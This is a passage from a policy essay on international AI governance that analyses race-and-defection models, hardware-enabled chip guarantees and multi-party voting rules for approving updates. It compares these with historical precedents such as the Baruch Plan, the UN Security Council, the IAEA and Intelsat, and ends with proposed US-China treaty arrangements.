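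Such a threat might work in the example of the two blocs, where a win is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Suppose a bloc that defects has a 90% chance of winning, so it expects 1.215 and its victim expects 0.135. Suppose also that the victim can strike the defector's data centres. The strike has a 20% chance of starting a nuclear war, which would leave both blocs with 0. Otherwise it ends the race, and the damage leaves both with 0.5. The victim expects 0.4 from striking, so it would rather strike than race from behind. The defector is deterred if it thinks the chance of a strike is more than about 26%.

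If the chance of nuclear war were 80%, striking would be worth only 0.1 and the threat to strike would not be credible. Small breaches are also hard to deter. If each new training run slightly improves a bloc's position, its rival may never face a single breach worth risking war over.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the United States or China would attack the other to stop its AI programme. Cyberattacks might not work. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so see no reason to attack.

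But the paper doesn't rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Governments may therefore take the threat of attack least seriously early on, when it could prevent a race. They may take it most seriously in a crisis, when carrying it out would be most dangerous.

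Mistakes are also likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of what it can do are often wrong. A government could attack a data centre that was following the rules, or miss one that was breaking them. If both sides fear a sudden loss of power, each may be quicker to use force in an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

Threatening to cut off a cheater's supply of chips or computing time would carry less risk of war. Export controls can't take back chips the cheater already has, but the threat could also work against those if they were built to run only with permission.

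### Where the models differ

The models disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what a disaster costs, what each side believes and what it can see:

| Model | Cost of a disaster | Belief about the rival | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Some Simple Economics of AGI* | Not in the security formula | Makes no difference to the choice | None |
| Aarne and Petrie | Same as losing the race | Will keep the agreement unless it sees a breach | Reflected in the first defector's chance of winning |
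| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | All future profits, for both firms | Will follow its equilibrium strategy | Immediate, or after a fixed delay |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | All future profits, for both firms | May be a type that never stops | Immediate, or after a random delay |
| Roussel and colleagues | Can be greater than the value of winning | Will follow its equilibrium strategy | None, since both states choose once |
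| Gan | Everything except the costs already paid | Will cheat if cheating pays | Random, and faster if the countries pay more |

Whether a member would gain by racing depends mostly on how much danger a race poses to everyone. If there is no shared risk, each side wants to be ahead. When the risk is high enough, a state may hold back even if its rival doesn't. At intermediate levels, firms or states may either race or hold back, and better monitoring can help them trust each other but can't by itself make them choose restraint.

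The firms in these models also know the danger, or at least agree about it, but real governments may not. If one government thinks the risk of catastrophe is 30% and another thinks it is 2%, the first may be happy with an agreement that the second intends to break. Sharing evidence about accidents and dangerous capabilities could then help as much as inspecting data centres, if the sceptical government trusted the evidence.

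### When two members cheat together

All these models have two players, so they can't show whether a group of members would gain by breaking away from the rest. Even if no member would gain by breaking an agreement alone, several might gain by breaking it together.

Suppose three blocs each get 1 from an agreement. A race has a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the winner gets 2.5, which allies can split. A bloc that defects alone has a 40% chance of winning, so it expects 2.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.9 and stays. Two blocs that defect together have a 95% chance of winning, so they expect about 2.14 between them, or 1.07 each, and they leave.

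The two allies might still hesitate to leave if they expected to race each other afterwards. If that second race also carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, their joint payoff would fall to about 1.92, less than the 2 they get by staying in the agreement. So their decision depends on whether they trust each other to share the prize.

The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* on how far the technology advances also holds for more than two firms, provided every firm immediately sees when another stops. But the argument covers only one firm's decision at a time, so it doesn't rule out two firms agreeing to continue together. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding states to their own model would leave less room for a moratorium.

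Punishment is also harder in a larger group. If one of two members cheats, the other can respond by racing, and only the cheater suffers. If one of five cheats and the other four respond by racing, they also endanger each other. They may prefer to keep the agreement among themselves, as the nine remaining states did when the tenth left. A member that expects this has less reason to fear punishment for cheating.

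Finally, the members who are supposed to detect a breach may take part in it. If an international agency relies on a cloud company's usage reports, a lab hiding a training run can offer the company a share of the profits. The host government might also ignore the breach if it expected to get the model. In two-player models, the speed of detection depends on the monitoring system, but in a larger group it also depends on who has joined the cheaters. The agency could guard against this by comparing the cloud company's reports with separate records of chip deliveries and electricity use, because the lab would then have to win over several parties.

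## Can shared control be built into the chips?

Engineers could probably build AI chips that keep a trustworthy record of their own use, or that block certain training runs unless several governments have agreed to them. An international agency would then depend less on a cloud company's honesty. But such chips are still years from widespread use, and states would probably quarrel over which rules the chips should enforce, much as they would over votes on a board.

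### How the hardware would work

The most detailed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues describe. Each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which all data and instructions pass through. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip.

To check a limit on training compute, the guarantee processors count operations. In a large run, thousands of chips pass intermediate results to one another, and each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt that records how much computation went into a result. The receipts must also record which chip did the work, so that no operations are counted twice. For example, if one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the correct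 total is 3,000. A simple counter would add the first chip's 2,000 again and reach 5,000. The system can then combine the receipts into a single claim, such as "this model took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train", without revealing the exact figure.

A lab could also prove that it had not done a forbidden run on a set of chips by showing that its permitted work used all their capacity. But no chip can record what people intend to do with a result. A search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

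An agreement could use this hardware in two ways. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only produce evidence. A lab can still start a forbidden run, but it can't then prove that it complied, and the other members can respond. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden runs automatically.

### How close the technology is

The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are the least mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. Inspections of data centres and records from cloud companies are deployable now. FlexHEG proofs and built-in off-switches still need research and development. A system that starts a training run only after several parties have signed is speculative, and no prototype exists.

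Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, but their own estimates make that look optimistic. Adding the hardware or new firmware to existing chips might take two to four years if the integration went smoothly. Designing it into new chips would take one to four years, and those chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier. If manufacturers began in December 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

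Technology for proving a chip's location is much closer to being usable. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) points out that such checks detect violations but don't prevent them, and that governments could later use the checks to monitor an international AI agreement.

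The United States may soon require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to check whether anyone has diverted them, under the Chip Security Act. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia told one of the bill's cosponsors it could do this, although its industry association had called the requirement "potentially infeasible". The cosponsor said Nvidia never put this in writing. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders have agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which makes it likely but not certain to become law.

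Even then, the chips themselves might not change. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version of the act that accepts periodic on-site audits as one option and gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement. The act also concerns where chips are and has no provisions for sharing control with other governments.

Hardware guarantees also do nothing about chips that lack them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposed agreements and finds that they focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. It cites Epoch AI's work, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but only 15% to a facility. Epoch looked only for large sites, so governments could find more, but the search gets harder as dangerous runs need fewer chips.

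### Who signs a change to the rules

AI changes quickly, so a ruleset would need updates. Consumer devices already accept new firmware only if it carries the manufacturer's digital signature. A flexHEG chip could instead require signatures from several parties. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers who those parties should be.

In its basic design, a few major states or blocs are "approvers", and all of them must sign every change, so each has a veto that protects it from rules aimed at its own industry. Smaller states could share one approver's seat as a bloc. Aarne and Petrie warn that the approver most willing to take risks would largely determine how strict the rules were. That approver can veto any tighter limit, like the lab in the deadlock over a compute limit, and adding approvers can only make this problem worse. If the chips left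 the factory with a strict limit, the most cautious approver could likewise veto any attempt to loosen it.

The main alternative is to require k of n votes and give some states more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie think even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. But if a state can't block a change alone, the others could pass rules that harm it, such as one that slows down a type of chip that mainly that state uses.

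If a change needs k of n votes to pass, a state needs n − k + 1 votes to block it. The paper gives n − k, which is one too few. When 7 of 10 votes are enough, for example, a state needs four to block a change, because with only three, the other seven could still pass it. The sample code in Petrie and Aarne's technical report confirms this, because it accepts an update as soon as it has counted k valid signatures.

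The extra vote matters because Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. In a system that requires eight of ten votes, the United States, China and the European Union might accept two votes each if they relied on the paper's figure, but the other voters could then outvote any one of them. With three votes each, all three would have a veto. But the tenth vote, perhaps a company's, would never affect the outcome, because a proposal would pass if all three powers supported it and fail otherwise.

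A design that is better for smaller members would give the three powers two votes each and four others one vote each, and require nine of the ten votes to make a change. Each power would still have a veto, and any two smaller members could block a change together.

States might accept a system without vetoes if they didn't know whom a supermajority would act against. Aarne and Petrie note that some could even welcome it as a check on any state that became too powerful. But the United States would probably refuse, because it has most of the world's AI compute and would be an obvious target. Without vetoes, members could also endlessly renegotiate any rules that mainly redistributed a fixed total of benefits among them.

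The quota could also vary with the type of change. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for rewriting the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within an agreed range. Because an update can change who signs future updates, the list of signers would need the strongest protection. Otherwise, a temporary majority could use one vote to shut the others out permanently.

### When the rules expire

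A new rule has no effect on a chip whose owner never installs it. The flexHEG design therefore makes each version of the rules expire, perhaps after three months, and locks any chip that doesn't have a newer version by then. Shorter periods bring new rules into force sooner but burden data centre operators more.

With expiry, every chip in the system locks if the approvers disagree, whereas without it the old rules stay in force. Any approver can therefore demand concessions in return for its signature. This moves power from the most risk-tolerant approver to whichever one would lose least from a shutdown. A state with few AI chips would be in a strong position, and the United States in a weak one. Aarne and Petrie consider the threat of a shutdown particularly dangerous if one approver has secretly freed its own chips from the rules, because it could then disable everyone else's just by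 refusing to sign.

Their main remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the current version. If very few signatures are enough, however, an approver could publicly agree to a stricter rule and quietly extend the old one for its own data centres. With five approvers, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures needed to extend | Members needed to extend the old rules secretly | Refusals needed to lock every chip |
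|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to six, so more protection against one danger means less against the other. Requiring a majority is a reasonable compromise with five approvers. It works less well with three, because any two could threaten to withhold an extension unless the third gave in, though carrying out the threat would also lock their own chips.

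Better technology might ease this trade-off. If each approver's signing key were kept inside a secure device that numbered every signature, the device could prevent the approver from signing two conflicting versions. An agreement could then safely allow extensions with one or two signatures. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research. However, easy extensions would bring back deadlock, since the old rules would stay in force during any disagreement.

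Chips could instead revert to a fallback ruleset when the current rules expire. The fallback would always permit computing on small clusters with slow outside connections, and specific jobs that authorities had permanently approved, such as running a model they judged safe. Petrie and colleagues compare this ruleset to a bill of rights. If a complete shutdown would cost a country $10 billion a month and the fallback preserved 80% of the value of its computing, the loss would be $2 billion a month, so an approver could demand much less in return for its signature.

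A fallback might also make it easier for states to accept k of n votes, because a state that lost a vote could keep using its chips for most purposes. But it would still be shut out of frontier research, and Aarne and Petrie think major states would probably not accept that indefinitely.

The fallback protects people only if it is permanent, so its designers couldn't reliably fix a security flaw in it later. They would also have to set its limits well in advance. If the limits were too generous, the full ruleset would restrain very little, and if they were too strict, the guarantee would be almost worthless. A cluster that is harmless today may become dangerous as algorithms improve. Aarne and Petrie expect a fallback to be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware.

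Another option is to leave the vetoes in place. Frontier development would then continue only while every major state consented, which some might think appropriate for a technology that could endanger them all. This would be easier to accept if expiry applied only to chips used for research, while chips running existing models could revert to the fallback.

### Proof or enforcement

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on enforced rules, because the victim of a breach can respond at once. Under enforced rules, a state that had secretly removed the restrictions on its chips could race ahead while its rivals' chips still blocked forbidden runs, and it could refuse to sign an update that would lift the restrictions on theirs. Enforced rules would be harder to abandon suddenly, though, because a state that wanted to leave openly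 would first have to produce ordinary chips, which would give the others time to react.

In the two-bloc model, a win is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If verification limits the first defector's chance of winning to 60%, defecting has an expected payoff of 0.81, less than the 1 a bloc gets by staying. Under enforced rules, a bloc that disabled the controls on its chips might have a 90% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 1.215. If a failed attempt would leave it with a payoff of 0.8, trying is worthwhile once its chance of success is above about 48%. Enforcement is therefore stable if the members trust the hardware, but it may be less stable than verification if they don't.

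The opposite worry is that verification leaves every member with large numbers of unrestricted chips, which it could immediately switch to forbidden training if the agreement collapsed. Aarne and Petrie call this a "compute overhang" and warn that it could lead to an extremely fast and dangerous race. Fear of such a race might discourage members from breaking the agreement, but it wouldn't help if the agreement broke down through a mistake or a false alarm. Aarne and Petrie also accept that verification would not be enough if a few hours of rule-breaking could bring a decisive advantage, though in April 2025 they thought this implausible.

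In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a way to remove the overhang. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training. Members of the group write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that governments would phase out the older chips once enough new ones were available, so that nobody could use them to restart the race.

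A limit built into the circuits needs no updates, so nobody can gain leverage over the others by refusing to sign one. But it also can't be changed if the danger turns out to be smaller than expected or different. Questions of control would also remain. If the chips ran only approved models, somebody would have to decide which models to approve. The proposal would also allow some training chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves", and states would presumably compete for access to those.

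Petrie and colleagues describe a compromise between proof and enforcement, which they call a binding commitment. An owner puts a set of chips under a rule for a fixed period and can't cancel it, and other parties can confirm this. Two rivals could take turns, each committing another tenth of its chips after the other had done the same, so neither would risk much at any one step. If they promised to renew each commitment well before it expired, a failure to renew would warn the other side. This wouldn't require a joint body to write the rules, but each side could leave when its current commitment ended.

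### Who holds the keys

A licensing system can single out one user, unlike a general rule that applies to everyone's chips. In its dispute with Anthropic, the US government had no easy way to switch off the company's computing. If the chips had needed regularly renewed federal licences, the government could have let Anthropic's expire.

Several governments could share the power to license chips. If a licence from any one of five governments is enough to run a chip, it stops only when all five refuse. This protects users from political pressure but lets one lenient government keep a dangerous run going. If the chip needs licences from all five, any one of them can stop it. This makes dangerous runs easier to stop but gives each government the means to blackmail a lab.

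Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political rather than technical, because many states won't accept that kind of leverage over them. Sharma (2026) notes in *'Kill switch'* that there is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting to remotely disabling chips over an export violation, though the next generation of chips may have the ability. American lawmakers also want AI kill switches, but Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is unclear who would use them and when that would be justified.

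Verification gives governments less new power than enforced rules do, because users know what they are proving and can refuse. A government could still punish those who refuse, so this protection depends on the law as well as the hardware. Under enforced rules, the founding agreement could try to forbid abusive updates in advance, but Petrie and colleagues doubt that early hardware could check for them, or that the people with the power to write rules would agree to limit that power.

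States would also have to trust the manufacturer. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and a rival might fear that a guarantee processor had been weakened in a similar way. Aarne and Petrie suggest an open design in which engineers from each side justify every choice to the other, followed by random tests of the finished chips. Testing one chip in a thousand would give a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised chips, and would almost certainly catch at least one of 10,000.

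If this were not enough, each device could contain two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock whenever their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules by itself. But either might be able to stop the other's chips by changing its own processor's output, which would give it a veto that nobody had agreed to.

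## Have states and companies shared control of a strategic technology before?

States and a private company ran a global satellite network together for years, and nearly every state without nuclear weapons has agreed to inspections of its nuclear material. But great powers have rarely let others outvote them on security. The most serious attempt to get them to accept this, for atomic energy in 1946, failed within months.

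| Case | Members | Voting rule | Vetoes | What members were offered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 12 states negotiated it | Not fully settled | None over punishment | American know-how, then American disarmament | Never adopted |
| UN Security Council | 5 permanent, 10 elected | 9 of 15 | The permanent five | For the great powers, the veto itself | Running since 1946 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nearly all states, with 35 on the agency's board | One vote each, usually a simple majority | None on the board | Civilian nuclear technology | Running since 1957 and 1970 |
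| Intelsat | The US and its allies at first, later many more | Weighted by use of the system | The US at first | Satellite service, profits and technical data | Privatised in 2001 |

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented it on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would run all dangerous nuclear activities and license the rest. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its know-how, but only once the control system was working. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch also demanded "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

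Under the UN Charter, the Security Council, which then had 11 members, could punish a country only with seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. On the Shapley-Shubik index, which measures voting power, each permanent member scored 0.197. If any seven votes had been enough to punish a violator, the Soviet Union's score would have fallen to 1/11, or 0.091.

Even that would have overstated Soviet power, because the index doesn't account for alliances, and only Poland sided with the Soviet Union on the commission. In the final vote, on 30 December, ten members voted in favour, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. If the Soviet Union expected to lose most votes by ten to two, it would have had very little power without a veto.

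According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto, and the Council did not adopt it.

The disagreement over voting was narrower than it looked. Kihss (1946), reporting for the New York Herald Tribune, quotes the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, accepting that inspectors could take decisions "by majority in appropriate cases". But he objected to losing the veto over punishment. Some prominent Americans thought this veto hardly mattered, because the only real punishment for a great power was war, and the other countries could go to war without the Council's permission.

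The order of the steps was a bigger problem. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable. The United States could have learned what it wanted and then walked away, which in effect gave it a hidden veto. The survey could also have identified targets for American bombers, and some American generals did favour a preventive war.

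Suppose the completed plan was worth 4 to the Soviet Union, while opening its sites and then seeing the plan abandoned would have left it 3 worse off. It should have accepted only if it saw more than a 3/7 chance, about 43%, that the United States would finish the process. The Soviet counterproposal shifted the risk to the United States by requiring the destruction of all atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Rivals can sometimes reduce such risks by taking small steps in turn, but a country that reveals the location of a secret plant can't make it secret again.

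Better sequencing would probably not have secured an agreement, because both governments thought they could do well without one. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. One war plan assumed it would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

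Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that any inspections could have satisfied both sides. Enough access to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. Chips that prove compliance without revealing what a lab is working on might ease this problem for compute.

An earlier American draft, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, would have spread the authority's plants across several countries so that no state would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed. Governments could do the same with jointly run data centres. But a country that seized a working data centre could presumably start a training run much sooner than it could build a bomb from a seized nuclear plant, which Baruch estimated would take up to 12 months.

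### The UN Security Council

The Security Council kept the veto that Baruch wanted to limit. Today it has five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) and ten members elected for two-year terms. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can block it by voting against it. Permanent members can abstain without blocking a decision, but the usual calculation of voting power doesn't account for this.

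An elected member is pivotal only if it comes ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members. The chance of coming ninth is 1/15. Of the 3,003 groups of eight that could come before it, 84 meet this condition. Its index is therefore 1/15 × 84/3,003, or about 0.002. The indices of the ten elected members add up to 0.019, which leaves about 0.196 for each permanent member.

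When the UN Security Council added four elected members in 1965, growing from 11 members to 15, each permanent member's voting power index barely fell, from 0.197 to 0.196. A compute board could likewise add many seats for smaller states without giving them much power.

Any seven of the ten elected members can block a decision together. If all ten always voted the same way, they would in effect have a sixth veto, and their combined index would rise from 0.019 to 1/6. But they rarely have enough in common to do this, and half of them leave every year.

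The great powers would not have joined without the veto. Elected members may receive payments, though no formal rule provides for them. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker estimated in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% while it sat on the Security Council. In theory, members without a veto get nothing when there is a fixed amount to divide, but a permanent member still needs nine votes and may value broad support.

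The division of power has lasted, much as the theory of veto players would predict. Changing the Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members, so no majority can take away their vetoes. But the Council can do little against any of the five. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine, although 11 of the 15 members voted for it. The Council could back the defence of South Korea in 1950 only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings.

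The great powers also find the Council easier to tolerate because they can usually act as they like when it deadlocks. A compute board with the same rules might last just as long, but it would be weakest against labs in the United States and China, where most frontier AI is developed.

### Inspections in return for technology

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments settled for less ambitious controls. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material to check that nobody has diverted it to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept these inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons but must negotiate towards disarmament.

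The IAEA's board has 35 members, each with one vote. The outgoing board chooses 13 of them, mainly for their advanced nuclear industries, and a conference of all the agency's member countries elects the other 22. Most decisions need a simple majority, while some, such as the budget, need two thirds. No board member has a veto. If the board finds that a country has broken its inspection agreement, it reports this to the Security Council, where the five permanent members do have vetoes.

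These voting rules are close to what Gromyko said he would accept in 1946, with majority decisions on inspection and a veto over punishment. They can work when no permanent member of the Security Council wants to protect the accused state. In February 2006 the IAEA board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Council, which imposed sanctions that December.

Majority voting hasn't made the board unstable, probably because the board has few resources to divide among its members. A majority can find that a country broke the rules, but it can't vote to take that country's uranium. For compute, this is a reason to let one body judge compliance by majority vote without also letting it decide who gets chips.

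The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it. France and China stayed out until 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. Most countries that joined gave up little, because they had no realistic prospect of building a bomb or were already under a great power's protection. This makes the treaty's large membership weaker evidence that countries with frontier labs would accept strict limits.

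Supplying nuclear technology in exchange for promises of peaceful use has also backfired. India made its 1974 nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier countries responded by coordinating their export controls. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

Nuclear inspectors have also missed secret work. Until the 1990s they mainly checked material that governments had declared, and they learned the extent of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors who visited only registered data centres could likewise miss work done elsewhere.

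### Intelsat

Intelsat, an organisation that owned and ran a global satellite network, is the closest precedent for a company and governments sharing control. In 1962 the US Congress set up a private company, Comsat, to build the network with other countries. Telecommunications companies could hold half of Comsat's shares and the public the other half. The president appointed three of its 15 directors. Comsat held the American share in Intelsat and at first managed the system.

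Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the bargain that the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia made in 1964. Members supplied capital and paid to use the satellites. They received a return on their investment and free access to inventions and technical data. Contracts went to members in proportion to their investment, if their price and quality were competitive.

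Votes depended on each member's expected use of the system, based on international telephone traffic. The United States probably started with 61%, though Forethought gives 60.1%. New members could take up to 17% of the votes, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, and Forethought reports that this left the United States with at least 50.5%. That fits a starting share of 61% better, because 83% of 61% is 50.6%, while 83% of 60.1% is only 49.9%. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so a 61% American share would have left 30.5% for the Europeans.

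With more than half the votes, the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed within 60 days. If the Europeans voted as one bloc and the other three countries as another, the power indices would have been:

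| Type of decision | United States | Europe | Canada, Japan and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Important, first 60 days | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Budgets, launches and similar, after 60 days | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Europe had a veto for the first 60 days. After that, the United States could turn for support to Canada, Japan and Australia, which it had brought into the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans. A compute board could use a similar temporary veto to give weaker members time to object without letting them block a decision forever, although a strong member could just wait for the veto to expire.

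In practice, Intelsat made most decisions unanimously. The United States had the money and technology to build a network alone, but it wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union. It also needed other countries to accept ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but didn't have the technology. Cooperation therefore produced more than the members could achieve separately, and the junior partners had little to gain by leaving. Both conditions favor a stable agreement.

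The 1964 agreements were temporary, and the Europeans accepted a junior role partly because the United States promised to negotiate permanent terms later. It kept that promise. From 1973 the permanent terms capped the American share of the votes at 40%, however much the country used the system, and Intelsat took over management from Comsat by 1979. A member with 40% can't pass a decision alone, though it can block any that needs more than 60%.

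The Europeans had good reason to believe this promise because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position when the talks resumed. If an AI leader were pulling further ahead, its partners would not have this reason to believe a similar promise.

Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to support it. It was privatised in 2001, 37 years after its founding. Members needed Intelsat less as they gained alternatives, and a compute agreement that relied on chips being scarce could weaken in the same way.

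Intelsat is better evidence that a joint AI project could work than that joint limits on AI could. It sold a useful service, armed forces kept their own classified satellites, and members never had to let one another shut down a military programme.

### What is different about AI

The first difference is who owns the technology. Governments controlled nuclear technology in the 1940s, and the US government had a monopoly on the country's rockets in the 1960s. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, was planning its own satellite system, but the government set up a new company, Comsat, instead. Private companies own nearly all of today's AI chips, so a government that wanted a new company to take the lead would have to buy, regulate or seize what existing companies have.

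AI also leaves less time to negotiate. Intelsat's first agreements came two years after the American law that began the process, and its permanent terms took about four more years once talks on them started. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 24 years after Baruch's speech. Better algorithms could make a compute threshold out of date before even a two-year negotiation ended. Rendall and colleagues add that the nuclear powers spent decades working out how to manage a crisis, and that nothing comparable exists for AI more advanced than people.

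It is also harder to check how people use AI than how they use nuclear technology. Other countries can detect a nuclear test, and inspectors can track uranium and plutonium. A data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work without looking any different. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful. Rivals may therefore find it harder to agree on a level that is enough for both.

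The United States could build satellites without its allies, but it depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands for advanced chips, which makes sharing control of AI more likely. Forethought expects this dependence to give the allies more bargaining power, though it could also slow the talks.

### Institutions that never formed

These cases are weak evidence of how often such arrangements succeed, because failed attempts are much harder to find. The Baruch Plan is well known because it reached the United Nations and left a large archive. Officials must have dropped many other ideas before anyone wrote a treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe mention proposals for international control of aviation between 1920 and 1945, which few people remember.

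Looking only at institutions that formed can also give the wrong idea about voting rules. Suppose states proposed 30 institutions with vetoes, of which six formed, and five without vetoes, of which two formed. The proposals without vetoes would have succeeded twice as often (40% compared with 20%). Yet three quarters of the institutions that formed would have vetoes, which might suggest that vetoes help proposals succeed.

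Chance also matters. One historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite speculates that if Stalin had died in autumn 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States.

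## What do the proposed institutions imply about who decides?

Most of the well-known proposals would let governments decide and give labs little role beyond complying. Two of them would put the United States and China jointly in charge. Others rely on each country's own regulators or on company shareholders, which would leave labs more freedom but do less to prevent a race. Smaller states would rarely get a vote that mattered, although several proposals offer them chips, money or access to AI.

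### Two governments in charge

The most detailed treaty text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their November 2025 draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors could enter.

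An Executive Council would run the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. A technical body would monitor chips and adjust the limits, but either government could veto its decisions. The council could amend the treaty alone, while other parties could only recommend changes.

Each of the two governments would score 1/2 on the Shapley-Shubik index, a measure of voting power, and every other party would score 0. Any division of the benefits between the two governments would be stable, as on any board where two members have vetoes.

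The draft allows for more council members. If a third joined under the same rule, each member would score 1/3. The MIRI researchers would rather keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, which fits Tsebelis's argument that change becomes less likely as the number of veto players grows.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) also depends on a deal between the two governments. In its Plan A, a scenario the group recommends rather than predicts, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but speaks only for himself, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments would control the supply of new chips, track down about 98.5% of existing ones, and put them in data centres that both could audit. Companies would keep training models under a capability ceiling, which both countries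 would raise at the same rate.

Plan A has no formal voting rule. All AI research would be open to everyone. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the plan as saying that if one country disliked what another was doing, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, make threats and shout, and finally agree to ban it in both countries.

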